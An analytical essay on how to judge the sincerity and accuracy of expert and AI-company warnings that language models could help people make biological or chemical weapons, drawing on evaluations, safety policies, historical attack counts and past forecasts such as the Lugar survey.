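# Calibration of expert judgements about AI-enabled chemical and biological misuse risk

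## What is claimed, and how meaning it differs from being right

Chemical and biological weapons kill or injure people with toxic substances or living agents such as bacteria and viruses. Since at least 2023, scientists, policy analysts and the heads of AI companies have warned that artificial intelligence could put such weapons within reach of more people. Most of them mean large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

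No AI-enabled biological attack has happened so far, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in 2026. Anyone estimating the danger therefore has to rely on expert judgement, much of it expressed as probabilities. Public argument about these judgements often confuses whether the people giving the warnings believe them with whether the warnings are right.

### One warning, five claims

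One of the fullest versions of the warning is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Fortune (2026) put its length at 20,000 words and noted that Amodei had warned about AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons before. He starts by observing that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that one person rarely has both. In his account, someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill at random usually lacks the skill and discipline.

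He fears that LLMs will undo this protection. In his view they are approaching, or may already have reached, the knowledge needed to make and release a biological weapon from start to finish. They could also guide a person of average ability through the process over weeks or months, much as tech support helps a customer fix a computer. If many malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, he writes, "sooner or later one of them will do it". He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but across millions of people and a few years he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties potentially in the millions or more.

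That passage contains five separate claims:

1. **Knowledge.** A model holds the information that a person would need.
2. **Uplift.** The model makes people better at the task than they would be with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet alone.
3. **Attempt.** Someone who gains the ability in this way decides to use it.
4. **Success.** The attempt works.
5. **Harm.** The result is a catastrophe, where most past attacks killed few people or none.

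The probabilities multiply along the chain. Someone who thinks each of the five claims is 90% likely, given the ones before it, should think the whole chain is about 59% likely. Someone who thinks each is 50% likely should arrive at about 3%. Two people can therefore differ by a factor of about twenty on the whole chain even if neither thinks any single claim is unlikely.

Amodei is not equally sure of all five claims. He hedges the one about knowledge. For uplift, he reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He does not give the baseline likelihood, and tripling a chance of one in a thousand gives only three in a thousand. He gives no number for attempts, and he calls doubt about whether people will make them the best objection to his view. A biological attack may well infect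 the attacker, is hard to direct at chosen victims, and may take more patience than most disturbed people have. He answers that motives change, that ideological terrorists have shown great patience, and that even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once".

How reliable that answer is depends on how likely each person capable of an attack is to carry one out, which nobody can observe and so has to be guessed. Suppose a million people could carry out an attack, and each independently has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is then about 10%. If each person is ten times more likely to act, it rises to about 63%; if ten times less likely, it falls to about 1%.

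### Agreement and disagreement about different links

Sceptics have doubted different things. According to Amodei, they said in 2023 that Google already supplied everything an LLM could, which is a doubt about uplift. Later, he says, they argued that LLMs offered theory but could not help anyone actually acquire a weapon, which is still a doubt about uplift but sets a higher bar. Others reply that society can block attacks by other means, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders. Someone who holds this view may accept that models have the knowledge and that it helps people, and deny only that attempts would succeed.

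For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera interviewed professionals with decades of laboratory experience. In her account, AI researchers look at how AI could help build a weapon, while biosecurity practitioners often start with whatever limits an attacker most, including why he would want a biological weapon at all. He cannot time or aim a virus, and a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack would serve almost any purpose better. AI makes those easier too. An AI researcher who says the danger is growing and a practitioner who calls it overstated may therefore not disagree about any facts.

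Some of the disputes are about facts, and the experts disagree widely. Two of Olvera's experts estimated how many Americans already have the skill and resources to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND, an American think-tank, estimated a number that could reach the tens of thousands, while Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70. Both figures are rough, but the difference matters. If tens of thousands of people could already do it and none has, then few capable people are willing, and teaching more people may add little risk. If fewer than a hundred could, their restraint is weak evidence about everyone else, and a tool that trained thousands would change the situation.

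The word "AI" also covers different tools. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing". Chatbots explain and troubleshoot, while biological design tools predict the structure of proteins or the effect of mutations. For now, the design tools are mostly useful to people who know what to enter and how to interpret the output. Warnings about novices therefore need different evidence from warnings about trained scientists.

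Hindustan Times reported that recent models outscore leading virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, and that a randomised trial in a working laboratory found no significant uplift for novices. Both findings can be true, because the test measures knowledge and the trial measures uplift, but people cite them against each other.

### Sincerity and accuracy

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes two basic virtues of truth, sincerity and accuracy, which correspond to meaning a statement and being right. Sincerity means that what people say reveals what they believe, and accuracy means that they do their best to acquire true beliefs.

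Accuracy in Williams's sense is a habit of care, and careful people can still be wrong. Colin McGinn made this point in his 2003 review of Williams's book for The New York Review of Books. A man found with a smoking gun over a corpse may be innocent despite strong evidence of his guilt, and someone who expects to win the lottery without any grounds may win it. *Truth and Truthfulness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives a similar case, in which a careful and honest lookout shouts that a bear is coming but is wrong, because the bear is an enemy in a bear suit. When judging warnings, the outcome matters as well as the effort, so from here on accuracy means believing or saying what is true. For a probability, it means being close to what the evidence and later events support.

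The two qualities combine in four ways, and McGinn's example of a cigarette executive can be stretched to cover them:

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere** | A doctor reads the evidence, concludes that smoking kills, and says so. | An executive has wishfully ignored the evidence and says, believing it, that cigarettes are harmless. |
| **Insincere** | A seller of filters privately thinks smoking harmless but says that it kills, because this sells filters. | An executive knows that cigarettes kill and denies it. |

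A speaker who does not care whether a claim is true fits neither row well. Pocius (2020), in *Truthfulness*, borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's contrast between this speaker and a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it.

Critics sometimes charge that AI companies warn about their products to advertise how powerful they are. Proof of this would be a reason not to take a company's word for its warning, but people often wrongly treat it as a reason to believe the opposite. Whether a model can help a novice make a weapon depends on the model, the novice and the laboratory, not on the company's motives.

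Under Bayes' rule, a listener who hears a warning should multiply the odds that it is true by the chance that the speaker would give it if it were true, divided by the chance that he would give it if it were false. If a company would issue the same warning in either case, that ratio is one, so the warning should neither raise nor lower the listener's odds.

A sincere speaker who cannot tell dangerous models from harmless ones will also give the same warning about both, so the likelihood ratio is again one. Sincere testimony is therefore evidence only when the speaker can tell the difference.

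### Being right about a probability

Most experts say that an attack has some chance of happening, and a single event rarely proves such a statement right or wrong. One remedy is to look at many forecasts together. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred different events a 10% chance. If about ten of them happen, her forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often such events occur. Luck alone could easily bring the count anywhere between four and sixteen. A count of thirty would mean that her probabilities were too low, and a count of one would mean that they were too high.

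Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, separate it from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Suppose again that ten events in a hundred occur. One forecaster gives every event a 10% probability. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. Another gives 50% to twenty events, ten of which happen, and 0% to the other eighty, none of which do. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts are far more useful because they narrow the possible events to twenty. A third gives 90% to the ten that happen and 30% to the rest. His probabilities separate the two groups perfectly, but they are badly calibrated, and a government that used them to set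 its budget would prepare for far more attacks than occurred.

The forecaster who says 10% every time is reporting the base rate, meaning how often a kind of event happened in a stated period. The rate depends on which events are counted. Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Her list also has four incidents that killed no one, and including them makes the base rate five times as high.

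Chemical attacks have been more common than biological ones, so forecasters have more cases from which to estimate a base rate. But chemical agents do not spread from person to person, so the amount released and the number of people nearby limit the deaths. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people, by Transformer's figures, and could have killed hundreds or perhaps thousands if the attackers had dispersed the agent as they first planned. Smallpox, which is contagious, killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. The doubt about chemical weapons is therefore whether an attack would be catastrophic, while the doubt about contagious agents is whether anyone will try to use them and succeed. The 2001 anthrax letters, the one fatal attack on Olvera's list, provide little evidence about how often to expect the kind of attack that worries Amodei most, because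 anthrax is not contagious.

Calibration is hard to check for rare events. If the true chance of a catastrophic attack were 2% a year, a forecaster who gave that figure would still have an even chance of seeing 34 years without one, during which they would look alarmist. Researchers therefore use scoring formulas to grade forecasters on questions that resolve sooner, and then have to argue that skill on those questions carries over to forecasts of rare events.

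Many forecasts about AI are also conditional, meaning they give a probability that assumes some other event has happened. A forecaster might put a 5% chance on an attack within ten years if models become able to coach novices, and 1% if they do not. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that models will become able to do this, her overall forecast is 2%. A newspaper that reports her forecast as 5% has more than doubled it. Only one of her two conditional forecasts can ever be compared with events, because only one of the two conditions will occur.

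### Who the experts are

No single profession has expertise in every step of the chain. Virologists know how experiments fail and what it takes to rescue them, which helps in judging uplift and the chance of success. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent takes far more than having the right genetic material. Virologists' expertise is little help in judging who would want to try, or how quickly AI models improve.

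Historians of weapons programmes know where real efforts got stuck, though state programmes are an imperfect guide to a lone attacker with a chatbot. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of cold-war bioweapons programmes, points to a paradox of uplift, in which users who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

AI evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, are the best placed to judge what information the newest systems can provide, but their tests leave gaps. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, told Transformer that the operational side of bioweapon development is less well understood than the laboratory side. Biosecurity analysts try to combine the evidence for governments. One such analyst, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, stressed that having the skills does not mean wanting to use them; the United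 States alone awards nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, and attacks remain extremely rare.

Researchers call all of these people domain experts, and often compare them with superforecasters, generalists whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. Superforecasters have practice using base rates and expressing uncertainty as probabilities. They usually have no laboratory training, and their record comes from a different kind of question. In the American intelligence tournament that Merkle and Hartman analysed, questions about elections, conflicts and markets stayed open for periods ranging from under a week to several months. It is uncertain whether their forecasting skill extends to a catastrophe that may never have happened before.

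The experts the public hears from may not be typical either. Olvera argues that the people who understand biological weapons best work in laboratories and government agencies and seldom write about them. Advocacy and policy organisations fill the gap, and in her view their incentives push them towards worst cases. Her evidence comes from interviews with practitioners rather than a representative survey, so it cannot show how common either view is among experts who do not speak publicly.

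## What incentives and conduct show about sincerity

In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, September 2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether the latest alarm about AI was a ploy to raise companies' valuations before they sold shares to the public. She also raised the possibility that it was a distraction from complaints about the companies' wealth and power. She did not know, but guessed that the truth lay somewhere in the middle. Others have been more certain. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation in 2023 against Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both men were talking about the dangers of AI in general, of which biological weapons are one.

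### The charge and the reply

The charge is strongest when it does not require anyone to have lied outright. A model that could guide a beginner through making a weapon would have to be very capable, so warning about it also promotes it. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a share offering, and investors have valued it at $965 billion, so it has an obvious reason to want its products to look powerful.

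A company's warnings can also lead to rules that hurt its competitors. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, urged the US Senate to make safety tests mandatory for all new models. Anthropic was already running such tests, and their fixed cost is a bigger burden for a small company than for a large one. Biosecurity groups raise money to work on the danger they describe. A researcher whose salary depends on a threat being taken seriously can be honest and still stop looking for reasons to doubt it.

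The usual reply is that warnings reduce sales. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We really don't want to impact customers", and customers are affected when a chatbot refuses ordinary biology questions. Amodei also testified to senators that rigorous safety standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary, which few people trying to sell AI would say.

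People with no model to sell give similar warnings, which a wish to sell Claude cannot explain. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, lists two academic computer scientists, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, as the other witnesses at Amodei's hearing. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, reported that researchers at six universities, including Johns Hopkins and Oxford, had warned about the misuse of biological AI models. They also cited a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. This doesn't show that the warnings are right. Academics also compete for grants and attention, and may rely on evidence that the companies supplied.

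Developers and biologists also have reasons to play the risk down. A developer that reports a dangerous ability has to pay for safeguards, may have to delay a launch, and gives its critics something to quote. Biologists who dislike new laboratory rules have a reason to call the danger overblown. Since people have motives both to exaggerate and to understate the risk, conduct is better evidence of sincerity, provided that an insincere speaker would have acted differently. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic published cases of people apparently trying to misuse Claude for biological weapons work. Bettelheim and Owens reported that the company also said it did not take these cases as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats", a statement that a company interested only in looking powerful would have left out.

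### Who pays for the warning

Anthropic took its best documented costly step in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to its report *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company added programs that scan questions and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the scanning used extra computing power and sometimes affected legitimate questions.

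The cost of ASL-3 seems to have been modest. Anthropic called the extra computing "moderate", and nine months later it said in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it had put the safeguards in place "at reasonable costs". Kaplan told Perrigo that the company had targeted only the most destructive weapons and had not tried to block every misuse. Claude was then bringing in over $2 billion a year, by Perrigo's figures. Some of the spending would have made sense even without the threat of terrorism, because the theft of a model is a commercial loss. ASL-3 therefore counts against the idea that the warnings are only talk, but a company that cared mainly about its reputation might have spent as much.

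An open letter published on 3 June 2026 required a much smaller sacrifice from its most famous signatories, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* described them as calling for laws to prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons. The letter's proposal is narrower. The Foundation for American Innovation helped to organise the letter and published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The proposed law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA, and makers of the machines that produce it, to check orders and customers. Sellers would also have to keep records, but AI developers would have no new duties.

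The signatories called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. One of them was Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book sceptical of many claims about AI. The more than one hundred signatures should therefore not be read as support for the view that AI has made biological attacks likely. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, however, wrote that AI and DNA synthesis together "can meaningfully lower the barrier to misuse".

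Executives of several DNA companies also signed the letter. Their signatures seem to be stronger evidence of sincerity because their companies would have to carry out the checks, but the letter notes that many of the largest sellers already screen orders voluntarily. A law would force their cheaper competitors to do the same, so the charge of regulatory capture applies here too. The American Enterprise Institute, a think-tank, answers this charge in *Competitive Compliance* (2026) by pointing to several free and open-source screening tools. These lower a small seller's costs, though someone still has to investigate the orders the software flags.

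### What "we cannot rule it out" asserts

Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 without concluding that the model was dangerous. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Kaplan told Perrigo, but he said it was close enough that "we can't rule it out". Anthropic's policy required the stricter safeguards if a model had reached a set level of ability, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

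OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. In *ChatGPT Agent*, a technical report on the model's risks, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements together might have put the new model over it.

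"We cannot rule it out" describes the state of the evidence, so someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerous can say it as sincerely as someone who thinks the chance is 80%. The statement can become true because a model has improved or because the tests are too weak to tell whether it is dangerous. Anthropic described the second case in 2026 as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high.

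A company might sincerely adopt safeguards even if it believed its model was probably harmless. Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million and would avert $1 billion in expected losses if the model turned out to be dangerous. They would be worth buying at any probability of danger above 1%, so even a company that thought the model was 95% likely to be harmless would have good reason to install them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative approved of this way of deciding in *Risky Business*, which praised OpenAI for choosing the higher classification without waiting for definitive evidence.

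When a company says it cannot rule out that its model is dangerous, no later test result can count against that statement, whether the model turns out to be dangerous or harmless. Nobody can therefore check the statement's calibration as they could check that of forecasts.

The phrase is informative when a company does not always use it. Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, and said it might loosen the safeguards on Opus 4 if further testing cleared the model, so the public could learn something from the change between the two models. OpenAI repeated its sentence about ChatGPT agent almost word for word in *GPT-5*, its report on a later model. The sentence will stop being informative if such repetition becomes routine.

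News reports tend not to distinguish a precaution from evidence of greater danger. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presented the classification of ChatGPT agent as a warning that the danger had grown. In Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), a member of OpenAI's staff was more careful. He couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but he thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without safeguards.

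### Consistency and broken promises

A speaker who changes his story to suit the audience is probably not reporting his beliefs. Amodei's public statements have been fairly consistent, though a well-run publicity campaign would be consistent too. He raised the danger from biology in 2023, when Anthropic was a much smaller company, and returned to it at length in his 2026 essay.

Comparing what companies say in public with what they say in private would be more revealing. In 2023 Amodei told senators that Anthropic had briefed government officials and private research institutes on its findings, and that all of them found the results "disquieting". That would mean his private and public messages agreed, but this is his own account. The best evidence of insincerity would be an internal memo that dismissed the risk while the company was warning about it, like the documents that discredited the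 tobacco industry. Sacks and LeCun argued from motive instead. Anthropic's registration statement may offer a better comparison once published, because American securities law makes companies liable for materially misleading investors. Anthropic's lawyers will have reason to object to both exaggeration and false reassurance.

Anthropic did worse on promises that became harder to keep. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The third version took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors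 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic had already changed its rules in May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, when it revised which company insiders the ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". No outsider could penalise the company for this, since the policy was voluntary and Anthropic judged its own compliance.

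An insincere company would drop a promise to pause before keeping it became costly. A sincere company might also drop it after coming to believe that its rivals would continue anyway, because pausing alone would be expensive and make the world little safer. Anthropic gave reasons of the second kind. It said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could implement the strictest safeguards alone. It replaced the pledge with promises of public safety goals, risk reports every three to six months, and outside review in some cases.

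The rewrite is therefore better evidence about the value of Anthropic's promises than about its beliefs. The company kept the biological safeguards, which did not prevent it from competing, and gave up the pledge that might have. In its explanation, it also admitted that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry, which is an awkward admission for a company supposedly using fear to win regulation.

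### A claim with a date on it

People who do not believe a warning, or do not care whether it is true, have good reason to keep it vague. Amodei's 2023 testimony is unusual because it gave a time frame. He told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the harder steps in producing a biological weapon. He said the systems of the time could supply some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw a "substantial risk" that AI "will be able to fill in all the missing pieces" if developers did not put appropriate guardrails in place. This could greatly widen the range of people technically able to carry out a large-scale attack.

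The claim lost some of its qualifications as it was repeated. The spoken version quoted in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* has no condition about guardrails. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that he feared people could use AI to create bioweapons "in as little as two years". A reader of that article could easily have mistaken a conditional claim about ability for a prediction that weapons would soon appear.

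His forecast window, July 2025 to July 2026, has closed. He did not predict an attack, so the absence of one does not count against him. His description of 2023 systems is hard to check because he gave the public only a coarse summary and offered senators the details in private.

The forecast about knowledge is easier to judge. At the start of the window, OpenAI asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that would not refuse their questions. They found that it answered knowledge questions at close to an expert's level but did worse on tasks it had to carry out itself. Its mistakes could still set back a semi-experienced user by months and cost thousands of dollars. Inexperienced users would also need practical laboratory skills and critical judgement. This was a large advance on what Amodei described in 2023, but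 some pieces were still missing. In February 2026, with five months of the window left, Anthropic still called the results on biological risk ambiguous, even after supporting an extensive laboratory trial.

The condition about guardrails makes Amodei's warning harder to judge, because developers did add them and the unprotected products he described never went on general sale. The nearest substitutes are versions that answer everything, like the one OpenAI gave its specialists. He also warned that malicious people might steal a model or repurpose an open-source one, in which case a company's guardrails might not help. Nobody has directly observed the last step, in which many more people become technically able to carry out an attack.

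On the evidence published by February 2026, he was right about the direction, but his full claim, that AI could supply every missing piece, remained unproven. That does not make it a failed prediction, because "substantial risk" could mean a probability below 50%. If he meant 30%, he expected the missing pieces to stay missing more often than not. He deserves some credit for naming a mechanism and a date, but others cannot score his forecast because he gave no probability.

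Bets are a stricter test of sincerity, since people who do not believe their own warnings should expect to lose money by betting on them. In the best-known bet on biological catastrophe, which predates modern chatbots, the astronomer Martin Rees staked $200 against the psychologist Steven Pinker that bioterror or a laboratory error would cause a million casualties in a single event by about the end of 2020. The stake was too small to reveal much about their beliefs, and winnings from a real catastrophe might be of little use to the winner. Bets on the results of planned tests and trials would avoid the second problem.

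### How far a sincere warning should move a listener

Even if every expert who warned were sincere, a warning might still be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that a sincere expert would warn with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low. Out of 100 such cases, the 20 with a high risk would produce 18 warnings and the 80 with a low risk would produce 48. Only 18 of the 66 warnings would be about a high risk, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to about 27%.

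Career choice can explain why honest experts would often warn about a low risk. Suppose the risk is low and 1,000 biologists look into it, but 100 of them misread the evidence and become worried. If 45% of the worried biologists and one in thirty of the others go to work in biosecurity, the field will have 45 worried members and 30 unworried ones, so 60% of its experts will give a warning. If the risk were high, 400 of the 1,000 might become worried. At the same rates of entry, the field would have 180 worried members and 20 unworried ones, and 90% would warn.

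Nobody in this example lies or exaggerates, but a warning from a randomly chosen member of the original 1,000 would be much stronger evidence than one from a member of the field. The randomly chosen person is four times as likely to be worried if the risk is high as if it is low, so their warning would raise the listener's estimate from 20% to 50%. Reassurance from a member of the field is also informative, because the people who chose this work were more worried to begin with. In the example, such reassurance should lower the estimate to about 6%.

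Insincerity makes little difference by comparison. If half of the experts in the field would warn regardless of what they believed, a warning would raise the listener's estimate to about 23% instead of 27%.

Several warnings can be much stronger evidence than one, but only if the people giving them reached their views separately. Five independent warnings of this kind would raise the listener's estimate from 20% to about 66%, while five from people who had all read the same company's test results would raise it little more than a single warning would.

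## Past attacks and past warnings

Experts warned about chemical and biological terrorism long before chatbots existed, and some gave dates or probabilities. Most of those dates have passed, so anyone can now compare the warnings with what happened. That comparison requires a count of attacks, and researchers' counts differ widely.

### The record

Violent groups and individuals outside government were responsible for 565 events involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents between 1990 and 2020, according to *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*. Chemical agents were involved in 434 events and biological agents in 123, with some events involving more than one kind. Terrorists used such weapons in 0.2% of attacks worldwide from 1970 to 2019, according to *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*,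 a medical paper on emergency planning.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo carried out the two best-known chemical attacks, both with the nerve agent sarin. The first injured about 500 people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. The second, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed 14 and injured 5,500, though Transformer reports only 50 severe injuries. In 2016, rockets carrying a chemical agent injured 1,500 people in Kirkuk, Iraq.

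Biological attacks have hurt fewer people. In 1984, attackers who wanted to influence a local election in Oregon contaminated the salad bars of ten restaurants, making 751 people ill but killing nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 sickened 22 people and killed five, according to Leitenberg's review essay on bioterrorism. By the time he wrote it, the US government had responded by authorising $57 billion for biological defence.

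Data on past chemical attacks are poor, even for famous cases. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* gives 7 deaths and 500 injuries for the Tokyo subway attack, figures that seem to belong to the Matsumoto attack. In more than a third of the 434 chemical events, the agent is listed only as an unknown poison or chemical.

The number of biological attacks counted depends more on the definition used than on errors. The table below compares five ways of counting them. The figures for states come from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, and the rest come from the 565-event list and Olvera.

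| What counts | Period | Number | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-state biological event | 1990–2020 | 123 | 4 |
| Olvera's list, including attacks that killed nobody | since the 1980s | 5 | about 0.1 |
| Fatal attacks on Olvera's list | since the 1980s | 1 | about 0.02 |
| Non-state attacks that killed 1,000 or more | any | 0 | 0 |
| Use or possible use by states | 1915–2000 | 18 | 0.2 |

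A forecaster can therefore say that non-state biological attacks happen either four times a year or about once in 45 years. Geography explains part of the gap, since the 123 events are worldwide and the incidents Olvera lists seem to be mainly American. The choice of years matters too. Eighteen cases in 85 years suggest a roughly 20% chance each year that a state will use biological weapons, but most of those cases happened before the Biological Weapons Convention banned such weapons, and the countries responsible no longer have programmes. Counting from 1975, when the treaty took effect, gives a lower rate.

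Forecasters had the same difficulty in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. Bridget Williams reported in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that they disagreed about whether to count only confirmed successes. Some wanted to include suspected attacks and failed attempts, or even cases where someone would have used a biological weapon if one had been available. Most counted only events that would have met the question's exact terms, which gave them a base rate of zero for most questions about biological weapons. The exception was the question about state attacks that killed at least 1,000 people, because Japan used biological weapons against China in the Second World War.

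A count of zero does not mean that the risk is zero, so these forecasters still had to decide how far above zero to set their estimates. There is also no recorded case of the attack that Amodei fears. Counting smaller incidents gives a forecaster more data, but most of those incidents are poisonings that could never have become an epidemic.

### Forecasts that have come due

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on weapons proliferation and national security. He received 85 replies. One question asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" in the next five years. Others extended the period to ten years or asked about chemical weapons instead. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported these answers:

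| Attack | Period | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 5 years | 10% | 19.7% |
| Biological | 10 years | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 5 years | 15% | 20.1% |
| Chemical | 10 years | 15% | 30.5% |

The experts disagreed widely about the chance of a biological attack within ten years. Three put it below 4% and four put it at 97% or more. They were also not a neutral sample. Lugar chose people whose opinions he respected and warned readers that the survey was not a scientific poll. Almost four-fifths of the respondents thought their country spent too little on preventing proliferation, and none thought it spent too much.

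In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) found that none of the attacks in the survey had happened and called the experts' predictive ability poor. That judgement is too harsh, although the four experts who answered 97% or more were badly wrong. In one comparison, they count only the experts who answered 0% as correct, but an expert who answered 20% was giving an 80% chance of a decade without an attack. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on weapons policy, made a similar mistake in thinking that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to be valid.

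Booker and colleagues' better point is that many of the respondents who put the ten-year chance of a biological attack between 50% and 59% had probably just written 50%. About 14% of respondents gave an answer in that band, compared with 9% in the band below and 4% in the band above. People often write 50% when they have no idea, and such answers raise the average without reflecting a belief that an attack is that likely.

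Lugar's highest estimates were for an attack of any kind, including nuclear and radiological ones. He put the risk as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these numbers came from. Combining the medians for the four kinds of attack as if they were independent gives 48% and 67%, so Lugar may have done roughly this calculation, which his own report warned against. Even if the 70% estimate was right, there was still a 30% chance of no such attack in ten years.

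Whether the chemical forecast was wrong depends on what "major" and "numerous fatalities" mean. In 2007 insurgents in Iraq set off a series of truck bombs that also released a toxic gas. Dozens of people died, though the explosions seem to have killed most of them. If those bombings count as a major chemical attack, the predicted event happened well within the first five years.

*World at Risk*, which a US commission published in December 2008, has the same problem. In a progress report, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) restated its forecast that, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It also restated that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. The director of national intelligence had publicly endorsed this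 assessment within a month of *World at Risk*'s release.

The forecast gave no death toll. If any chemical weapon counts, the forecast came true, because terrorists kept using chemicals throughout those years. But the commission clearly meant something much worse. In its progress report, it expected an attack, probably biological, that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies", and no such attack happened.

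The condition about decisive action is a weak defence of the forecast. In January 2010 the commission gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack and wrote that the danger was growing faster than the country's defences. So by the commission's own account, almost a quarter of the forecast period had passed without decisive action.

Missing one forecast of slightly over 50% is little evidence of poor judgement. The commission's reasoning is easier to fault. It wrote that al-Qaeda was already well able to develop and use biological weapons, and in the next sentence that al-Qaeda would acquire this ability if it recruited skilled scientists. It also wrote that governments should plan as if whatever was likely "WILL occur". This may be prudent, but readers could easily take it as a prediction.

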